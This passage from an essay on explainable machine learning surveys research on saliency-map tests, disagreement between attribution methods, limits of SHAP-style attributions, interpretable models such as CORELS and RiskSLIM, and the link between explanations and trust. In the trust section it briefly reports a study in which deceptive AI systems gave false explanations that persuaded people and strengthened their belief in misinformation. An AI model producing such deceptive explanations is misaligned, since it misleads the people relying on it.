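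The failing maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard tool that outlines the objects in a picture without a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues used a very small network to show why edges can appear regardless of training. The network passes one 3 × 3 filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The derivative at any pixel depends only on which of the nearby results were positive. This pattern is constant across a uniform patch of the image and changes at an edge, so edges stand out even if the filter is random. People often expect a network to use the edges of an object, so a map of them is plausible.

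These tests can show that a method is inadequate for some purposes, but a method that passes may still be unfaithful. For example, a program that used a network's weights to generate meaningless patterns would pass the model randomisation test, because new weights would produce new patterns.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questioned these failures, finding that the results of the model randomisation test depend on the images and the task. Its experiments used pictures of several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. On these tasks, both simple gradients and guided backpropagation passed the test, because they highlighted the right object in trained networks and produced visibly different maps for random ones. The paper concludes that the checks give no reason to prefer one method to the other, and notes that nobody generally knows what the correct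 saliency map is.

Model randomisation has since become a routine check for new methods. All the methods compared in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) passed it on a synthetic dataset. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses it to argue that a new image classifier relies on the regions it highlights. That conclusion is too strong, because the test shows only that the highlighted regions depend on the weights.

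### Methods that disagree with each other

When two methods explain the same output differently, a user has to decide which to believe. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 said they had often encountered such disagreements. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal that disagreed on whether a bankruptcy counted for or against the refusal.

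Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement by applying LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods to models trained on data about defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. One neural network used seven facts about a defendant to predict whether COMPAS would rate that person high-risk. For some defendants, ten of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods disagreed more about the news classifier. For most pairs, under 10 per cent of the top 11 words appeared in the same position on both lists. With photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked image regions in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90, while two gradient-based methods that ranked single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

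In a separate study, 25 researchers and engineers compared pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and said which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Choosing the more intuitive explanation favours plausibility, which may be unrelated to faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues report that 86 per cent of responses about resolving disagreements between explanations at work described an arbitrary rule of thumb or no method, but only 14 people answered that question, so the percentage is imprecise.

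Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being unfaithful, because they may measure different things. Suppose a model's score is 3*a* + *b*, and for one case *a* = 1 and *b* = 10. A gradient method measures how fast the score changes with each input, which is 3 for *a* and 1 for *b*. Another method multiplies each input's gradient by its value to show how much that input contributed to the score, which is 3 for *a* and 10 for *b*. The two methods rank the inputs in opposite orders, and both are right. This pair was among those that consistently disagreed in the tests on defendants.

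Practitioners seem to understand only part of this. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed, 24 said that the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable, but many still treated differences in the top features or their order as a disagreement. In the example above, there is no reason to expect the same order. A list of the "most important" features is incomplete without a definition of "important".

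Krishna and colleagues suggest that explanation methods may also disagree because they make different errors, since a more complex model is harder to approximate. They found that disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to train models so that explanation methods disagree less about them. This spares users a difficult choice between explanations, but the methods could still agree on a wrong one.

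### What an attribution cannot guarantee

A user may be unable to answer a practical question even with one clearly defined method. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved this for methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is **complete** if its attributions always add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some comparison data. It is **linear** if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

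The problem appears even in a model with a single input. The table shows two invented models that estimate the risk of default from income alone.

| Income | Model 1's estimate | Model 2's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| $28,000 (Dana) | 32% | 32% |
| $40,000 | 8% | 36% |
| $60,000 | 4% | 2% |
| Average | 20% | 20% |

If these four applicants are the comparison data, SHAP must give Dana's income 32 − 20 = 12 points in both models. But a raise to $40,000 would bring her estimate under the bank's 20 per cent limit in Model 1 and increase it in Model 2, so she cannot tell from the 12 points whether earning more would help.

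The theorem generalises this example. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near a given case and any attribution, some model has both, because its outputs elsewhere can be adjusted to move the average. A model in which risk rises with income and one in which it falls can therefore give the same attribution. Now suppose a user tries to tell the two kinds of behaviour apart from the attribution alone. Let sensitivity be the user's worst-case chance of detecting one behaviour when it is present, and specificity the worst-case chance of correctly ruling it out when it is not. Then

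specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin would score 0.5 on both, which is already the best balance the theorem allows.

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its present value, and the comparison data must include values outside the small range the user is asking about. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size normally meet this second condition. For linear models, which do not, the common attribution methods reveal the behaviour correctly.

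The theorem covers only the worst case, so it doesn't establish how often attributions mislead people about the models developers train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets, including one of credit applications, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and asked, for 20 cases per dataset, whether increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They found the true answers by changing the feature by up to 10 per cent of its range and running the network.

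SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Simple gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because they describe the model's behaviour near the input being explained. On images, every method did about as well as guessing. These results suggest that the theorem matters in practice, though they cover only two questions and fairly small networks.

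People have relied on such inferences in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a cancer-trial study in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the survival results. The theorem shows only that the Shapley values could not guarantee this conclusion, which may still be true.

The alternative they recommend is to run the model repeatedly with different inputs. Suppose the output can change at most *L* times as fast as the feature, and a user wants to detect an effect of size ε when the feature changes by up to δ. They show that *n* runs at random values are enough to detect it with probability

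1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))<sup>*n*</sup>,

with no false alarms. If *L* = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a probability of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent. The cost rises steeply when several features change together, and ten features require roughly 20,000 runs.

### Explanations that follow the output

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, tested for a different fault, which they call explanatory inversion. A method has this fault when it credits features because they correlate with the output, whether or not they helped produce it.

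Their main experiment adds a misleading clue after training, when the model can no longer learn to use it. If the model doesn't use the clue, a faithful explanation should not attribute the answer to it. For example, they trained a network to distinguish circles from squares, then put a bright pixel in the top-left corner of every test image that contained a square. They also trained a language model to detect sentences containing "apple" or "banana", then inserted the word "peach" into 95 per cent of those sentences. In a table where two of the six columns determined the answer, they made one of the other four correlate with it.

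Tan and colleagues combine two measurements into an inversion score. *R* measures how closely attributions follow changes in the output, and *F* measures how well they match the effect of removing each feature. The score is

√((*R*² + (1 − *F*)²)/2),

which runs from 0 for an ideal explanation to 1 for complete inversion. The table shows some of the scores as percentages.

| Model and method | Before the clue | After the clue |
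|---|---|---|
| Neural network on tabular data, SHAP | 25.7 | 42.3 |
| Neural network on tabular data, LIME | 26.8 | 43.6 |
| Image network, SHAP | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| Image network, LIME | 53.8 | 62.1 |
| Language model, SHAP | 60.9 | 70.8 |
| Language model, LIME | 58.0 | 58.5 |

The scores rose in all 15 combinations of model and method, though LIME's score for the language model barely moved. On the tabular data, where the researchers knew which features mattered, the attributions also became less accurate. For the neural network, SHAP's similarity to the correct answer fell from 88 to 83 per cent. This modest fall suggests that the clue only partly distorted the explanations.

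The scores above zero do not show that every method tested suffers from inversion, as Tan and colleagues conclude. *F* is the average change in the output when each feature is removed, weighted by the attributions. If removing any single word from a sentence hardly changes the output, *F* will be low even for a perfect explanation. *R* is also questionable, since a good attribution ought to follow changes in the output to some extent. The rise after the clue appears is better evidence, but a network that has never seen a bright corner pixel may react to one, and an explanation that highlights the pixel would then be correct.

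They also propose a remedy, which alters the input slightly several times and reduces the attribution of any feature whose score is unstable. The remedy lowered the inversion scores throughout, but it reduced the rise caused by the clue by only 1.8 points on average, and in four of the 15 combinations the rise was larger with the remedy.

### How faithful an explanation needs to be

Jacovi and Goldberg think researchers have spent too much effort showing that methods are not perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies the model and so loses information, which means a determined critic will always find a case where it fails. They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead. A method might be faithful enough for classifying film reviews but not for answering questions, or reliable for only some kinds of input. This is a reasonable response to demands for perfect faithfulness, but it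 requires measurements that Jacovi and Goldberg left for future work.

How faithful an explanation needs to be also depends on what the reader does with it. Rudin describes a medical network that responded to the word "portable" printed on X-ray images instead of to the patient's anatomy, and concedes that even an explanation model would have exposed the fault. An engineer who saw the word highlighted could erase it and run the network again, losing only a few minutes if the highlighting was misleading.

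*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* makes a similar case for post-hoc methods in drug discovery, where they can suggest which parts of a genetic sequence to study and laboratory experiments can then test the suggestion. It also argues that explanations can reveal biases that nobody thought to measure. If an explanation of a hiring model gives weight to "Woman" in "Member of Woman's Chess Club", an auditor has a reason to investigate. Standard fairness statistics can miss such problems because someone must choose in advance which attributes to compare. One hospital's hiring software, for instance, accepted only candidates with programming experience for jobs that involved entering patient data.

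In all these cases, the explanation is a lead that someone then checks. But the network may still be using the word "portable" even if an explanation does not highlight it, as the experiments on hidden bias and near-zero attributions suggest. An auditor can therefore use post-hoc methods to look for faults but should not certify a model because they reveal none.

Dana is in a weaker position than the engineer or the auditor because she receives only one explanation and can't check it without access to the network. Even if the method worked for other applicants, that doesn't help her much if it failed for her. The bank could check the explanation by running the network without the missed payments before it sends her the list.

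## Using interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes

Dana could check for herself why the bank refused her if it used a model she could read. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin wants developers to train one model that a person can follow instead of fitting a second model to explain a black box. Depending on the field, that might be a short list of rules, a score that adds up a few points, or a model in which an extra missed payment can never lower the estimated risk.

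### The CORELS rules and COMPAS

Rudin's main example is the CORELS list. Its three rules, applied in order, predict arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences.

The list looks like a rule of thumb, but CORELS found it by searching for the list *f* that minimises

(share of training cases that *f* gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in *f*).

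If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it removes at least one percentage point of error. Trying every possible list of rules could take longer than the age of the universe, but CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them without testing them. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

COMPAS, the secret score that American courts use, requires more than 130 factors. Rudin reports that on data from Broward County, Florida, it and the CORELS list have similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. A short list is also less likely to contain clerical errors. If clerks enter 1 per cent of factors wrongly, about 73 per cent of 130-factor questionnaires will contain an error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3 per cent of three-factor ones. Neither COMPAS nor the CORELS list considers the seriousness of the current charge. Judges can see this omission by reading the CORELS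 list, but many may not know that COMPAS has it too.

Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching its accuracy doesn't show that three rules can match a neural network. The other studies she cites are more relevant, because they found that standard and interpretable machine-learning methods predicted re-arrest about equally well under many definitions. Similar error rates also don't show that either model is accurate enough to influence who goes to jail.

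A rule list predicts only yes or no, but other interpretable models can estimate probabilities. Rudin shows a scorecard that the RiskSLIM algorithm produced to estimate the probability of arrest within three years of release. A person gets one point for at least two prior arrests, another for at least five, one for any prior arrest under a local ordinance, and one for being 18 to 24 at release. Anyone aged 40 or over loses a point.

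| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

Someone released at 22 with three prior arrests, none for violating a local ordinance, scores 2 and has an estimated risk of 73.1 per cent.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

DARPA's 2016 call for proposals included a chart that showed more accurate kinds of model as harder to explain. Rudin objects that the chart was not based on data and that neither axis had a scale. She adds that a real comparison would depend on the choice of algorithms, and that it would be unfair to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a neural network from 2018.

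Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* conflict, which is a narrower claim than saying they never conflict. Her argument concerns data with meaningful features, such as age or income. In the 2018 workshop version of her paper, she made exceptions for images, speech and some language tasks. In image processing, for example, a model has to build its own features from pixels.

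Her view came partly from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, including manhole fires and explosions. The records included dispatchers' typed notes and accounts of cables from the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. But power engineers could read the simpler models, and their comments helped the team correct the data and some false assumptions about it, which improved the predictions significantly. The team's most accurate models were sparse, meaning they used few features. This is only one project, and a black box could also have benefited from the corrected data, so it is better evidence that readable models help developers than that the final model has to be readable.

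Credit data allow a more direct comparison of interpretable models and black boxes. In 2018 the American credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares seven kinds of model on the contest's data. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was right 69.7 per cent of the time, and an eight-layer neural network 72.2 per cent. An interpretable model that adds up scores for groups of related features did best, at 73.8 per cent. Each figure is uncertain by about two points, so the small differences mean little. A single decision tree with seven endpoints also reached about 72 per cent.

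### Sets of equally accurate models

The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many equally good models for the same data the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a murder. A Rashomon set contains every model of a given kind that performs nearly as well as the best one. If *L* measures a model's error, *f*\* is the best model and ε is a small tolerance, *f* belongs to the set when

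*L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + ε.

Rudin and colleagues use these sets to argue that accurate, simple models should often exist:

1. When outcomes are noisy, many different models predict them about equally well.
2. Most complex models have a simpler model close to them, which gives nearly the same outputs.
3. A large set of good models therefore probably includes a simple one.

Noise here means that identical inputs can have different outcomes. Two people may submit identical loan applications, and one may later fall ill and default. No model can learn this from the application. A complex model that fits such chance outcomes in the training data will do worse on new cases, so the analyst has to simplify it anyway.

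The second premise can fail. Rudin and colleagues grant that the set may be tiny when a complicated function determines every outcome exactly, and they point out that anyone approximating a black box is in this situation. The bank's network always gives the same estimate for the same application, so a decision tree that imitates it will probably have to sacrifice either simplicity or fidelity. Borrowers' repayment records, however, are noisy, so a small tree trained directly on them might predict defaults as well as the network does, even if it imitates the network poorly. This is a strong reason to try an interpretable model before fitting a surrogate.

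Having many good models also creates a problem, because two accurate, readable models can give an applicant different reasons and may reach different decisions. For example, when Rudin and colleagues scrambled the values of one feature in the FICO data, the share of available credit a person is using, the error of a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) rose by 23 per cent, while the error of the interpretable additive model did not change.

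Rudin considers this variety an advantage because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. For some simple kinds of model, algorithms can now list all the good ones, and one tool displays the 1,365 best sparse trees for the COMPAS data. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) is about how to choose among equally accurate models for a particular user. But if one of these models would have approved Dana, she could reasonably ask why the bank chose another, and she couldn't find the answer by reading the chosen model.

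### Recent tests on tabular data

Much of the newer evidence concerns generalised additive models, which have the form

score = *c* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ).

A person can plot each *f* as a curve and read from it, for example, how risk changes with age. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) tested seven such models against seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets (data in rows and columns) and found "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability.

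A larger comparison is less favourable. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on 51 datasets and rated them with Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. The table shows four of the models after tuning, each combining several versions of itself. The last column shows how much lower the best method's error was than the model's on each dataset, on average.

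| Model | Elo score | Best method's error was lower by |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1569 | 6.4% |
| Explainable boosting machine (additive) | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | 1201 | 14.9% |
| Linear model | 919 | 30.6% |

The 277-point gap between the first two means that the neural network should beat the additive model on about five datasets in six. But Elo scores are based on how often a method wins, not by how much. The last column implies that when an additive model has an error of 0.20, the best method would typically have an error of about 0.17. That difference could matter to a bank with a million customers. However, the additive model scored slightly higher than the random forest, which is a black box.

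These results count against any general claim that readable models lose nothing on tabular data. They do not directly test Rudin's theory, because Erickson and colleagues did not sort the datasets by how noisy they were. Erickson and colleagues also kept each dataset fixed, and they accept that better features could change the ranking. In New York, readable models had helped most with constructing better features.

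The poor result for linear models fits another of Rudin's arguments. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) suggests that Breiman believed in a trade-off because he was thinking of linear models and early decision trees. A linear model has to change the predicted risk of re-arrest by the same amount for each year of age, whereas an additive model can let the risk fall and then level off, as it should.

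*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models perform worse when the outcome depends mainly on interactions among many features. There can also be a trade-off between accuracy and readability among interpretable models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, without any black boxes. Adding powers and products of features to a linear model made it more accurate at predicting quantities but harder to read. A method that searches for the best small decision tree produced smaller trees than the usual method, with only slightly lower accuracy.

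Some researchers are trying to make neural networks for tabular data interpretable. *XNNTab* (2025) describes one such network that matched XGBoost, a leading black-box model built from decision trees, on two datasets and performed slightly worse on four others.

### Images and language

Rudin now uses noise to define the limits of her claim. She accepts that extremely complex networks dominate image and language tasks, and says that these tasks have little noise. For example, a photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair. Her argument from noisy outcomes therefore gives no reason to expect a simple model to match the networks on these tasks. This means her claim leaves out much of what people now call AI, but it still applies to many of the decisions she was concerned about, such as bail and loans.

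Rudin, who had hoped to make image networks partly interpretable, describes one that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. It adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species, and was about as accurate as the network its developers had built it from. The similarities are part of the calculation, so nobody has to guess afterwards which comparisons counted. But the layers that turn the photograph into features are still those of a deep network, so a birdwatcher can see that the network matched two heads but not why it scored them as similar.

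Rudin and colleagues recommend interpretable models by default for many high-stakes decisions, but exempt cases where no reason is needed, a black box is always right, or building an interpretable model is impractical. The second exemption is hard to apply, because a perfect record on past cases does not guarantee that a model will be right about the next one.

### Cost and trade secrets

Even when a readable model would be accurate, a company may prefer not to sell one. Rudin sees no clear way to profit from three rules that anyone can copy, and points out that owners have a reason to make secret models complicated so that rivals cannot reconstruct them. Interpretable models can also take more computing time and require analysts who know the field. She thinks the extra effort is worthwhile for high-stakes decisions because the harm from a flawed model would outweigh it. However, that harm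 may fall on a prisoner rather than on the company.

Companies also argue that secrecy stops people from gaming a model. Rudin replies that a good score should reward real improvement, so that someone who raises a credit score has become a better borrower. This works for paying bills on time, but less well for features that merely correlate with reliability, which an applicant might change without becoming more likely to repay.

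Her solution is to ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. She suggests paying developers a lump sum for models they then release to the public. A weaker version of the ban would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable models were on the same task. The stronger rule depends on what "equally well" means. The *TabArena* results suggest that a company could often show a small advantage for its black box, so a regulator would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a model people can read. Under the weaker rule, the regulator would at least know the size of the difference in accuracy.

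### Whether an interpretable model explains itself

Rudin writes that interpretable models "provide their own explanations", which are faithful to what the model computes. But the rule that flags a person may not show what would have to be different for him to avoid being flagged. The third CORELS rule flags a 22-year-old with five prior offences because he has more than three. If he had two or three, the second rule would flag him instead, so he would need fewer than two to avoid being flagged.

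Anyone with the whole list can work this out in a minute, without a second model that might be wrong. The list needs almost no explication because it is already a clear statement of what the model does. But an output isn't explained until someone uses the list to find what that output depended on. This is easy with three rules but can be harder with a longer model.

Rudin suggests, for example, that a bank could use hundreds of separate rules for refusing loans and show each applicant only one that applied. One rule might be "at least four bad past accounts", and another might combine a recent missed payment with a high share of accounts in arrears. Any rule that applied would be a true and sufficient reason for the refusal. But if two rules applied and the bank showed only one, the applicant could fix that problem and be refused again.

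People can also follow every step of a model and still find it puzzling. The CORELS list flags a man of 20 with no prior offences but not a man of 21 with the same record. Rudin and colleagues say that users are rarely satisfied with the first interpretable model they see, because they can see its flaws. They consider this an advantage, because an analyst can then look for a better model in the Rashomon set. Because judgements of understandability are subjective, Billa and colleagues measured readability by counting terms and branches, but these counts don't measure whether a rule makes sense to the person reading it.

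The list also gives no reason why age matters, just as MYCIN's rules left out the medical reasons behind them. Rudin accepts this limit. She says past crimes help predict future ones without causing them, so a re-arrest model can be interpretable but have no causal meaning. To study causes, she prefers to compare people who are almost identical except in one respect. Even with a readable model, a bank would need a study of that kind to tell Dana whether missing payments makes people more likely to default.

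## Understanding a decision and justifying it

Suppose the bank truthfully tells Dana that it refused her because she had missed two payments. She now understands how the decision came about, but she may still think it unacceptable, perhaps because she was in hospital when the payments fell due, and she may or may not trust the bank's model. People want explanations to help them understand a decision, judge whether it is acceptable and decide whether to trust the model, but an explanation can help with one of these without helping with the others. If a model refused people because of their race, an accurate explanation would make the refusals understandable but would not justify them. Zerilli thinks most research on explainable AI aims to help people judge whether automated decisions are justified.

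### Inscrutable models and nonintuitive ones

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that calls for explanation treat two different problems as one. A model is **inscrutable** if its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that nobody can follow them in practice. It is **nonintuitive** if people can follow its rules but cannot think of a sensible reason why those rules should work.

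Selbst and Barocas use Lipton's simulatability as their test for inscrutability. A model is harder to simulate if it has many variables, or if its output changes at an uneven rate, goes up and down as an input rises, or makes sudden jumps. A model with none of these features can still be nonintuitive. They quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagines marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat at breakfast. Such a rule could be very short, but the link between fruit and shoes would still be nonintuitive.

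Explaining a model can cure inscrutability by telling people what the rules are, but it does not tell them why those are the rules. Selbst and Barocas think people usually fill this gap with intuition without noticing. A doctor who sees that the pneumonia model treats asthma as a sign of low risk knows at once that something is wrong. If the model had relied on skin cancer instead, the doctor could not easily tell whether the pattern was real or a quirk of the hospital's records.

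People can also find a false explanation intuitive. While writing about the wolf and husky classifier, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had appeared in the snow, and realised that either version would have convinced them. Restricting models to genuine causes would not remove the difficulty, because causes can be counterintuitive too. Mood, sleep and food all affect what a person does, often in ways nobody would guess.

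### A readable model with an odd rule

In one of their examples, a study found that employees who had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. Suppose a bank finds a similar pattern among borrowers and replaces its network with a scorecard. An applicant gets two points for missing two or more payments, one for earning less than $30,000, and one for applying through the browser that came with the computer. The bank refuses anyone with two points or more.

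Dana's brother earns the same as she does and has missed no payments. He used the browser that came with his computer, so he scored two and the bank refused him. With a different browser he would have scored one and got the loan. He can work this out himself from the scorecard.

Suppose the rule also predicts well. Among past borrowers with his income and payment record, 12 per cent of those who used the supplied browser defaulted, compared with 6 per cent of the others. He would still want to know why browser choice is related to repayment, and the scorecard doesn't show this. People who install their own browser may be careful in other ways, or they may be more likely to belong to one racial group, in which case the browser partly stands in for race. The scorecard would look the same in both cases, but the refusal would be much harder to defend in the second.

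Some legal scholars would settle such cases with a default rule. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich imagine a hiring model that relies on musical taste, which correlates with both job performance and membership in a legally protected group. They would presume that the model is really using group membership unless the employer can explain why musical taste predicts performance. Selbst and Barocas object that musical taste might reflect some other, unidentified characteristic. They also point out that banning unexplained patterns could rule out models that reduce discrimination. Computer scientists who rely on experts to remove obvious errors have the opposite default, keeping any pattern that does not look wrong. Neither default helps anyone investigate the browser rule.

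### Recording the choices behind a model

Selbst and Barocas would require developers to document how and why they built a model, including the project's aims and constraints, how these shaped the model, and how the organisation uses its outputs. A lender, for example, has to decide whether to predict defaults or profits and what to do with the predictions. One lender might automatically refuse anyone whose risk of default is above 50 per cent, while a credit union might ask a loan officer to review everyone between 40 and 60 per cent. A predatory lender could use the same predictions to find people who would accept very high interest rates, and anyone could condemn that practice without looking inside the model.

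Selbst and Barocas illustrate the benefit of good records with an imaginary lawsuit. A lender uses social media data that predict default for no obvious reason, and Black applicants sue because it refuses them more often. If the law required an intuitive link between the data and default, the lender's engineer could say only that the two are correlated, and the lender would lose. With good records, she might be able to show that her team had tested the model with and without the social media data, and that including the data had narrowed the racial gap. She might instead be able to show that more intuitive features worked equally well but cost too much to collect. Selbst and Barocas think a court should at least consider both reasons, although cost is the more debatable one.

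The records useful to Dana's brother would show whether the bank had checked the browser rule for racial effects and how well the scorecard predicted without it. If dropping the rule made almost no difference to accuracy, the bank would have little reason to keep it. But even full records would explain only why the bank adopted the rule, not why browsers are connected with repayment.

The developers also write these records, and may leave out options that would embarrass them. Selbst and Barocas suggest either publishing the records, as American agencies do with environmental impact statements, or keeping them private until a lawsuit or an audit. In a lawsuit, lawyers could question the developers under oath, which gives some protection against selective records. Selbst and Barocas accept that some models will still be hard to judge.

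### Whether readable models help people catch mistakes

Documentation is mainly for courts and regulators. A loan officer who uses a model every day needs to notice when it is wrong, and many people expect a readable model to help. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. In the main comparison, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but the model used either two features or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden.

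The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom had no model. Participants practised on 10 apartments and were then tested on 12 more. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments were meant to mislead. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

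People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best, so they understood it better. But they followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box followed theirs. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average by copying the model. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the weights corrected the model's mistake less than people who could not. The results were much the same when 750 new participants saw prices scaled down to typical American levels.

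The other two experiments suggest a reason. In one, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting it. In the other, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again made unwarned participants worse at correcting the model, but made no significant difference to those who were warned. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment. This is plausible, though they inferred it from people's estimates and did not measure attention. Their explanation suggests that a bank could ask its loan officers to assess an application before they see the model's prediction.

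The experiments covered one kind of model and one task, and the participants were not experts. The experiments also provide some evidence for readable models, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the traps by reading the model's weight on bathrooms and seeing where it would go wrong. A readable model may therefore help people who have time to study it, such as developers and auditors, even if it does not help someone working through a list of cases.

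### Explanations and trust

*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. This gives some support to the common belief that explanations increase trust, but it does not show that the trust is deserved.

In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues found that people accept empty explanations. They had someone ask to jump the queue for a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60 per cent of people agreed to a request with no reason, and 93 per cent agreed when the person added "because I have to make copies", which gives no information. When the person gave a real reason, being in a rush, 94 per cent agreed. With 20 pages, however, only 24 per cent agreed when the person gave no reason or the empty one, while 42 per cent agreed when the person gave the real reason.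 People may look more closely at a reason when more is at stake.

In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues compared real and empty explanations in a nutrition app. Their 30 participants reported similar levels of trust in both cases, but a study that small could easily have missed a difference. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that false explanations from AI systems can also persuade people, strengthening their belief in misinformation.

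Other experiments show that people do not always fall for bad explanations. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) describes a test of classifiers that were right 97, 76 or 3 per cent of the time, each with faithful explanations, random ones or none. Neither kind of explanation increased people's reported trust in any classifier, and adding explanations to the most accurate one reduced it. With the 76 per cent classifier, people's behaviour showed the most trust when the explanations were faithful and the most mistrust when they were random. By contrast, in *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), explanations raised trust scores whether they were rules, pictures or text. The effect seems to depend on the task and on what people expected beforehand.

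A better test than trust is whether people follow a system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that explanations made people feel they understood the system better and trust it more, which partly accounts for why they over-relied on it more. But people who scored higher on an objective test of which features mattered also made better decisions with the system. Feeling that one understands a model can therefore have different effects from actually understanding it. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) also cites evidence that people often trust algorithmic advice without any explanation.

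### Robbins and the principle of explicability

These mixed results give some support to critics who think explanation is the wrong thing to demand. One of their targets is the principle of explicability, which Luciano Floridi and colleagues proposed in 2018 as part of an ethical framework for AI. Floridi and his colleagues want people to be able to obtain "a factual, direct, and clear explanation of the decision-making process" when an AI system makes a socially significant decision.

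Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, replies that only some decisions need explaining, whoever or whatever makes them. He demands an explanation when his daughter hits her brother, but not when she suddenly starts to dance. He thinks requiring AI to be explicable in general is as odd as requiring it of children.

Robbins's examples include software that detects signs of cardiac arrest in emergency calls. It was 93 per cent accurate, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and on average 30 seconds faster. A general requirement of explicability would keep it out of use. Robbins argues that it can do no harm, because if it misses a case the operator is no worse off than without it. But he acknowledges the concern that operators might come to rely on it and stop listening for the signs themselves. He also says that software for detecting skin cancer need not be explainable,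 since a positive finding leads only to a biopsy. This overlooks patients whose cancer the software wrongly classifies as harmless, so fewer decisions may be safe to leave unexplained than Robbins suggests.

Even when a decision needs explaining, Robbins argues, an explanation is useful only if someone can tell whether the reasons in it are acceptable. On this argument, a bank that already knows debt is an acceptable reason for a refusal and height is not can write a program that uses only the acceptable reasons, so it has no need for machine learning. But the bank may still need machine learning, because it can know that debt and missed payments are acceptable reasons without knowing how much each should count. An algorithm can learn those weights from the data, as RiskSLIM did for its scorecard. People can also recognise a bad reason, such as race, without having a complete list of good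 ones.

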